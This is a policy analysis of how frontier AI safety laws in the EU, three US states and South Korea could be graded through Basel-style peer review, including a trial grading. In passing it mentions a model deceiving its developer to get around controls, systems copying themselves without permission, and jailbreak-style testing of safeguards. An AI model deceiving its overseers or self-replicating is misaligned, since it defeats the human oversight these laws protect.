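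Each party reports what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies. The parties will discuss implementation in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret and apply the text. Each party must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. None of this is peer review, because each country describes its own measures and no outside team has to read its laws.

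The parties could turn their reporting into peer review without amending the treaty, because the Council of Europe has let the Conference decide the format and process for the reports. The Conference could ask for a table that matches each article of the treaty with a domestic rule, and appoint experts from other countries to check it. But the Conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a single party might be able to block this.

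### ISO standards

National rules would be easier to compare line by line with ISO's main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, because it has numbered requirements for how an organisation should manage AI, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Companies can hire auditors to certify that they meet these requirements. ISO also has an established process for revising its standards, which would help because AI changes quickly.

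But the ISO standard covers a company's management system, not the safety of a particular model. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified companies could reach different decisions about the same dangerous model, much as they could under the Seoul commitments. ISO wrote the standard for any organisation that works with AI, from a frontier developer to a hospital that buys a scheduling tool. ISO also charges for its standards, so outsiders would have to buy a copy to check a grade based on one.

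ISO's members are national standards bodies, some of which are private organisations. These bodies can agree on technical wording but cannot promise that their governments will put it into law. An ISO standard could still supply definitions or test methods for a text that governments adopt. The G7 encourages developers to help write such standards.

### What the OECD checks

The only international monitoring of a frontier AI text so far covers companies. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, which does research and sets standards for mostly rich countries, to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the Hiroshima code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). In response, the OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 about how organisations manage AI risks, and it publishes the answers.

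Nineteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had reported by that April, when the OECD published *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The first round eventually produced 25 reports. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version, which more than 50 organisations promised to complete (OECD, 2026).

By 19 November, the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had reported again. The Canadian developer Cohere and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, had reported for the first time. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has reported in both rounds. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much of the frontier industry takes part. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had promised reports, but neither is on the 2026 list. No Chinese organisation is on the list for either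 year.

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials check that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but nobody checks whether its answers are true. A company that wrote "we test every model before release" would pass even if each test lasted ten minutes. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or acting contrary to its report. But the OECD does not investigate, so a journalist or a former employee would probably have to expose the problem first.

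The reports do have some value. In its analysis of the first round, the OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure. The new version has different questions for model developers and for companies that only use AI, which should make the answers easier to compare.

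Hersey also points out that the companies stressed how EU legislation influences the way they govern AI. If so, a binding law in one large market may affect developers more than a voluntary code that seven governments support. It would then make sense for a peer review to start with the laws and use the company reports as supporting evidence.

### Who could run the reviews

The OECD is the most obvious candidate. It already has staff for the Hiroshima AI Process, and its members have long reviewed one another's policies in other fields. But China is not a member, and the OECD would need a new mandate from governments, because its present task is to collect voluntary reports from organisations.

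Government institutes that test AI models have more technical knowledge. At the 2024 Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). A network of their institutes began work that November and has since tested models jointly. In 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

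These institutes could judge whether a law's testing requirement makes technical sense, but most of them do not write or enforce rules. Most of the Basel Committee's members do both, so when an assessor finds a gap in a capital rule, the regulator under review can often correct it before the cut-off date. A testing institute would have to pass the finding on to a ministry or a parliament. China is outside this network too.

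A new body could include China and bring regulators and institutes together, but governments would have to agree on its membership and powers before it could start work on the text. The Basel Committee had existed for almost four decades when it started the RCAP. It would be simpler for the OECD to provide the secretariat and the institutes to lend experts to each review team, with non-members such as China invited to take part.

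### The United States and China

The leading frontier developers are mostly American or Chinese, so a review without these two countries would miss most of them. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with the next round due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents.

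The official US and Chinese statements are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The difference may only be stylistic, but a reference text has to define which systems it covers. If one side meant all AI and the other only systems far more capable than people, they would be agreeing to different things.

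Before Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary said the talks should help the two countries share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Shared testing practice would help a future standard, because a law cannot set a common threshold unless regulators measure the same thing.

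Accounts of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety but does not describe any, and its claim remains unconfirmed. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. These are aims, so an assessor could not compare a law with them.

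Both countries belong to the Basel Committee and the FSB and have let foreign officials grade their banking rules, so neither objects to peer review as such. National security is a more serious obstacle for AI, since governments regard the best models as strategic assets. A review confined to published laws would avoid much of this problem because the assessors would not need to see a model.

Basel assessors know that their own country's rules will be reviewed too, because every member has banks. Few countries have frontier AI developers. If most reviewers came from countries without any, they could demand strict rules without burdening their own companies, and the American and Chinese governments would have reason to distrust the result. Giving those two countries more influence over the grades could make the reviews too lenient.

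### Proposals for certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) contains the most relevant proposal, an international AI organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards, and each would write them into law and enforce them. The organisation would check whether each country's oversight met the standards. The idea draws on the international regimes for civil aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

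A practical advantage of certifying countries is that a national regulator can inspect a developer's secrets under its own law, and the international body only needs to check that the regulator does so properly. Trager and colleagues also wanted members to refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and to be able to withhold inputs such as advanced chips from those countries.

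The proposal assumes a standard that does not exist. Trager and colleagues gave much more detail on how rules would be enforced than on what they would be. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves out the part that governments have found hardest. More than two years after the Seoul summit, they have not agreed on a shared threshold.

In *The AI Power Paradox* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, used the FSB as their model instead. They proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board that would bring national regulators together to prevent AI crises or keep them from spreading, along with a scientific panel and a separate arrangement between the United States and China. Inflection supported the Hiroshima code when the G7 adopted it, according to the company's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*.

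Such a board could start sooner than a certifier because it could work without a detailed text, as the FSB did when it reviewed crypto-asset rules. But Bremmer and Suleyman were thinking more of managing crises than of reviewing laws.

The 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose signatories include prominent AI scientists and former heads of government, offers a different way to get an agreed text. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things that AI must never do. Prohibitions are easier to compare than management duties. If the text banned systems that copy themselves to other computers without permission, an assessor could quickly see whether a country's law contained the ban. Lawyers would still argue about what counts as permission, just as they argue about the Basel text. The deadline is weeks away, and the talks between the United States and China have produced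 nothing so specific.

Any text agreed now could soon be out of date. If governments took as long as they did over the final Basel III rules, AI models would change a great deal before anyone graded a law. Governments could reduce this problem by starting with duties that do not depend on a particular test, such as publishing a safety framework, reporting serious incidents within a fixed number of days and protecting employees who raise concerns. They could add thresholds later. Until then, a country could earn a top grade for sound procedures while its developers released dangerous models, so the published report would have to make clear what the grade covered.

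### What would give a grade force

The Basel Committee relies on publicity, and other members don't have to respond when one gets a poor grade. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, can put more pressure on countries. Neither body can make law, and both have experts from other countries review each member. FATF reviewers grade both what a country's laws require and how well its system works.

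A country with serious weaknesses can be put on the FATF's "grey list". Many banks then treat the country's customers with extra suspicion, although the FATF does not ask them to, and this makes payments slower and more expensive. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that a listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The true effect is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. For a smaller group of countries on its "black list", the FATF does call on members to take measures.

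The FATF's lists work because international banks already have to assess the risk of each customer and country, and a listing fits easily into that process. AI has no equivalent process. A company that buys access to a model does not normally ask whether the developer's home country has adequate safety laws, and it may not care as long as the model works.

Governments could create the demand themselves. The import bans that Trager and colleagues suggested would be the harshest method, and they would work best against the countries that matter least. A small country that hosts data centres would suffer badly if it lost access to chips. But to punish the United States for failing a review, other countries would have to cut their own businesses off from American models. The FATF has a similar imbalance, having put Türkiye and South Africa on its grey list but never the United States.

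If a poor grade could trigger chip restrictions, the assessed country would suspect that its rivals had written the grade for commercial or military reasons, and it would fight every finding much harder than the EU fought its Basel grade in 2014. China objected to such rules days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department issued new ones on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times.

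Rewards might be easier to agree on. Suppose a developer sells in five jurisdictions that each require a four-week safety test before release, and it has to take the tests one after another. If the regulators accepted one another's tests, the developer would need only one and would save 16 weeks. Governments could offer this recognition only to developers from countries with a good grade. Each country's industry would then have a reason to support stricter rules at home.

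Before accepting a foreign test, regulators would need to know that the foreign regulator had the staff to check the results and the power to stop a release, even if the law requiring the test was well written. An RCAP-style review would not show this. Reviewers would have to examine enforcement, as the FATF does, by interviewing officials and looking at actual cases, including some that governments would prefer to keep secret.

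## A trial grading of EU, US and South Korean frontier AI rules

If assessors applied the Basel method to frontier AI laws today, they would probably grade the European Union largely compliant. The United States and South Korea would both get the lowest grade if assessors counted the AI models their laws leave out, and a better grade if they counted the developers left out.

These grades are only an illustration. No government has agreed to the reference text or filled in a self-assessment, and no developer has supplied data.

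### A reference text with four components

The G7's Hiroshima code covers suitable subjects but is too vague to grade against, so the trial turns four of its commitments into firm duties. They apply to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. The developer must:

1. assess severe risks before release, and publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it deals with them;
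2. report serious incidents to a public authority within 15 days of discovering them, including any theft of model weights;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft by outsiders or its own staff;
4. have an independent expert evaluate each new model before release.

The reference text takes its threshold from the EU and its deadline from California, not from the code. Using the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations favours the EU, because the American and South Korean laws start at 10²⁶. If the reference text also started at 10²⁶, their thresholds would no longer count as deviations, and the EU would get no credit for covering more models.

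The cut-off date is 30 November 2026.

### The laws under review

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Under Article 55, its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains in much more detail how developers can do this.

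The United States has no federal equivalent, so the trial relies on three state laws. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December but thought it wasn't specific enough. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

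The three states use nearly the same definitions. Their rules cover catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. Most duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York therefore aligned its law with another jurisdiction's without a peer review, though it had a finished law to copy.

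South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree have applied since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 32 contains the safety duties for "high-performance" AI. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials called these duties a world first. That is true only among countries, since the EU's duties had applied since August 2025.

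| Law | Training threshold (operations) | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
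| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | None in the Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The thresholds refer to the total number of calculations in training, not to the speed of a computer. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* mistakenly describes the Korean threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second. No existing computer is anywhere near that fast, so a law worded that way would cover nothing.

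The penalties differ widely. For a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million for a first violation in New York. California originally planned a maximum of $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. South Korea fines breaches such as ignoring the minister's order to correct a problem (IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*), so a developer that neglects a safety duty apparently risks a fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct it.

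The reference text sets no minimum penalty, so these differences are not deviations. Assessors would still have to ask whether a $20,000 fine has any practical effect on a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

### Which documents count

The EU's Code of Practice passes some of the Basel Committee's seven tests for a binding document. It is public and mostly clear, and it has a defined place under the AI Act, because signatories can rely on it to show that they comply. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, so the Commission would have to show that the developer had also failed in its much broader duties under the Act. There is little precedent to suggest how a court would decide.

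Assessors would therefore probably grade the Act alone and use the Code only to interpret it. This would leave the EU's most precise rules ungraded. The Code gives developers two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on what happened, and normally calls for outside evaluators, whereas the Act sets no fixed deadline and does not require them. The EU could object that companies that have signed the Code treat it as binding, and how companies view a document is a factor in the Basel tests. This argument is weaker for companies that have not signed.

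The White House accord of September 2026 is easier to grade. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that President Trump called it "morally binding". No court could enforce it, so it cannot count even if every signatory keeps its promises. A federal order on frontier models is also voluntary, and it lets the director of the National Security Agency set the threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

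The state laws are binding, but they may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot override a state law by itself. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to displace it with a federal law (pre-emption).

The Basel Committee's rules conflict here. Assessors judge whether a rule is likely to last, which gives them reason to consider the federal threat to the state laws, but they are also supposed to ignore possible changes after the cut-off date. The trial excludes such changes and counts the state laws, because guessing what Congress will do would make the grade a political forecast. Repeal by the states themselves seems unlikely, at least in Illinois, where the House passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)).

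The states have also prepared for a federal law that does not displace theirs. In California and New York, a developer can meet its incident-reporting duty by following a designated federal rule that is at least as strict. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer follow a federal rule in place of the whole state law, but only if that rule also requires equivalent independent audits. In all three states, a developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it has violated state law.

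South Korea has a clear hierarchy of documents. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the decree puts the Act into practice, ministerial notices add the details, and guidelines give non-binding advice. Assessors could count the Act, the decree and any final notices. The draft notice combined the 10²⁶ threshold with further risk-based criteria, so they would need to ask the ministry whether a model has to meet both. If it does, the law covers fewer models than the threshold suggests. The trial assumes that the threshold alone is enough.

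### Deviations from the reference text

#### Published safety frameworks

California already meets this component for the developers it covers. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must say what kind of information they removed and why.

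The EU and South Korea require developers to assess and reduce risks, but neither requires them to publish a framework. Even under the EU's Code, developers send the full framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. South Korean law requires developers to submit results to the ministry. The public in both places must therefore rely on the regulator to notice a weak framework. The gap seems limited, since both sets of rules cover most of the component.

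#### Incident reports

The American deadlines for reporting incidents are all acceptable, and New York and Illinois allow only a fifth as much time as California. But all three states define incidents too narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

If criminals copy a model in March and use it in an attack that kills someone in September, the developer may have known about the theft for six months without having to tell the state. The state then loses the time when a warning would have been most useful. California's legislators deliberately limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One important exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside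 a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The American gap counts as significant in this trial because Basel assessors look three years ahead, and there is a reasonable chance that someone will steal a frontier model in that time.

The EU Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. The Act is unclear on whether a theft qualifies, but the Code counts theft as a serious incident and allows five days to report it. The trial treats the EU's gap as limited because the Act can be read to include theft, while the American laws cannot. South Korea's Act has a larger gap because it requires developers to monitor and respond to incidents but sets no deadline for reporting them.

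#### Security of model weights

The EU Act directly requires adequate protection for the model and the equipment it runs on. "Adequate" is vague, but the reference text is no more precise, so there is no deviation.

In the American states, a developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights and then do what it has described. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could in theory comply by publishing a poor security plan and following it. Publication makes this less likely, since customers and rivals would see the plan. South Korea's Act imposes only a general duty to reduce risks and has no specific requirement for weights.

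#### Independent evaluation

No jurisdiction meets this component. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them do it themselves. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to report how far those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

Illinois comes closest. It is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor once a year. The auditor sees unredacted documents, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the report but can redact sensitive parts, and even state authorities are entitled only to a redacted copy.

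But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and followed its own framework. If the framework calls for a weak test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and the developer ran that test, an auditor could report full compliance without testing the model itself. The audit is useful but does not replace an independent evaluation, and it starts 13 months after the cut-off date.

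Congress may adopt a stronger rule. A bipartisan discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act" would have the federal government license the auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). Because it is only a draft, it cannot count toward the US grade.

### How many models the higher threshold misses

The difference in thresholds affects all four components, since a model below the threshold escapes every duty. It is also the easiest deviation to measure:

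share missed = models above 10²⁵ but not above 10²⁶ ÷ all models above 10²⁵

The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Crowell & Moring put the number above 10²⁶ at only a handful in 2026. If 30 models exceed the lower threshold and five exceed the higher one, the American and South Korean laws would not cover 25 of the 30, or 83%.

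These figures are rough and from different years. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders have to estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no model had reached South Korea's threshold, although Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was above it. A Basel team could ask the supervisor for the banks' actual figures, but an AI team would need a government that could demand them from developers, including foreign ones.

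The assessors could instead count developers. If there are six frontier developers and each of the five largest models belongs to a different one, the higher threshold misses one developer out of six, or 17%.

Both calculations use the same laws and models, but the results differ because a large developer may have one model above 10²⁶ and several below it. Counting developers treats such a company as covered, even though the duties don't apply to its smaller models.

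### The grades

The trial uses made-up thresholds because there are no published Basel ones. The effect counts as none if a law misses less than 5% of models or developers, limited up to 25%, significant up to 75%, and severe above that. Unquantified deviations can then only lower a grade, as in a Basel review.

| Component | EU, either measure | US, by models | US, by developers | South Korea, by models | South Korea, by developers |
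|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Largely compliant | Non-compliant | Largely compliant | Non-compliant | Largely compliant |
| Incident reports | Largely compliant | Non-compliant | Partially non-compliant | Non-compliant | Partially non-compliant |
| Security of weights | Compliant | Non-compliant | Largely compliant | Non-compliant | Partially non-compliant |
| Independent evaluation | Partially non-compliant | Non-compliant | Partially non-compliant | Non-compliant | Non-compliant |
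| Overall | Largely compliant | Non-compliant | Partially non-compliant | Non-compliant | Partially non-compliant |

Using the other measure changes seven of the eight American and South Korean component grades, and both countries' overall grades. The exception is South Korea's grade for independent evaluation, because its law does not require independent evaluation of any model. The EU's grades stay the same because its threshold matches the reference text.

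The EU's overall grade is the highest the one-notch guidance allows, since its worst component is partially non-compliant. A stricter team might grade it lower, because the lack of outside evaluators is more serious when frameworks aren't published. In the EU's favour, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the Code of Practice counted as binding, the EU's grades would rise to compliant for incident reports and largely compliant for independent evaluation, but its overall grade would stay the same.

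The American grades are much less secure. They depend on treating three state laws as if they covered the whole country. This is generous, though a developer that sells nationwide can hardly avoid California and New York. If a court or Congress overturned those laws, the United States would have adopted no rules that count toward the grades, and every American grade would be non-compliant under either measure.

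### Why banks are easier to compare

Basel assessors can add up faults as different as a mortgage risk weight that is too low and a missing deduction for insurance holdings, because both raise a bank's capital ratio. Frontier AI laws have no such common unit, so nobody can say whether a missing evaluation is worse than a reporting deadline 12 days longer, or by how much.

The capital ratio also compares a bank's protection with its risk, whereas counting models or developers measures only how much a law covers. A law that required only one phone call to the government from the developer of each model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would cover all of those models, even though a phone call gives little protection. The content of each duty therefore has to be judged separately, without numbers, and those judgements are as open to dispute as the choice of what to count.

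The small number of developers makes the problem worse. The EU's sample in 2014 had 20 banks, but there are only six frontier developers, so each counts for 17 percentage points. If one of the five covered developers had revenue below $500 million, it would escape most of the American duties. The share of developers missed would rise to 33%, and the American grades for safety frameworks and security would fall to partially non-compliant.

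### Possible substitutes for the capital ratio

Assessors could weight models by the computation used to train them. If each of the five largest models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and each of the other 25 took 3 × 10²⁵, the smaller models would account for 7.5 × 10²⁶ of the 22.5 × 10²⁶ total. The higher threshold would then miss 33% of the computation, which is a significant effect on the trial's scale.

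| What the assessors count | Share missed by a threshold of 10²⁶ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 83% | Severe |
| Training computation | 33% | Significant |
| Frontier developers | 17% | Limited |

Three reasonable measures give three different results. Weighting by computation is closest to what Basel assessors do, since a large loan affects a bank's ratio more than a small one. But computation is a poor guide to danger, because a developer can train a smaller model on carefully chosen data to outperform a larger general model at a particular dangerous task.

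Usage is another possible measure. If the five largest models handled 95% of requests to frontier models, a law that covered only those five would miss 5% of use. This measure makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud. It works badly for a stolen model, because one group could use it to cause a disaster while adding little to total usage.

The best substitute would measure what a rule achieves. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model. Twenty succeed against the safeguards the reference text requires, and 80 succeed against those a national law requires. The national law's safeguards let through four times as many, and assessors could compare that ratio across countries. Government testing institutes could run such tests, but they would need access to the models and an agreed set of attacks. The results would go out of date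 when users found new ways around the safeguards, and they would not cover security or incident reports, which would need their own tests.

Fair competition would be easier to measure than safety, because its effects can be measured in money. Suppose a required independent evaluation costs $2 million and delays a model's release by two weeks, and the model would have earned $10 million a week in profit. A developer in a country without the requirement would have a $22 million advantage. Assessors could add this to the cost of audits and reports, as long as developers did not exaggerate their expected profits. They would have to judge safety separately, because an expensive requirement may do little to prevent harm.

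### Models and laws that change during a review

A Basel assessment now takes about twelve months, and the number of models above a fixed compute threshold can multiply in that time. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a handful in 2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

This growth could change a grade even if no law changes. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. The higher threshold would miss 56% of models at the low end of these ranges and 52% at the high end, so the effect would drop from severe to significant. On the threshold alone, the American and South Korean grades would rise from non-compliant to partially non-compliant, even though the public would be no better protected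 from the models still outside the law.

The laws have also changed quickly. A team that began work in January 2026, for a report in January 2027, would have started just as the Californian and South Korean rules took effect. New York rewrote its law in March and Illinois passed a new one in May, so the team would have had to compare both texts before a cut-off date in October. That is manageable with three short laws, but much harder with a reference text as long as Basel's.

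Governments could respond to a draft grade at different speeds. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and South Korea's government can amend its threshold without parliament because it is in a decree. Either could plausibly correct its threshold before a cut-off date. The American thresholds are in state statutes, so the states could miss the date even if everyone agreed that the thresholds were wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can adopt the changes.

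Assessors could reduce the delay by reading the laws and counting the models separately. Reading the laws takes months but needs repeating only when a law changes. Counting models takes much less time, so assessors could recount just before publication and every few months afterwards. Basel reviews of liquidity also used figures from several dates.

A threshold that moves with the technology would need less frequent correction. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering all models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the rule would apply, because a competitor might finish a much larger model first. Under California's law, the Department of Technology should prefer definitions that let developers know before training begins whether they are covered, and that outsiders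 can verify. A fixed threshold gives developers more certainty, but outsiders would struggle to verify which models meet either kind of threshold while developers keep their training figures secret.
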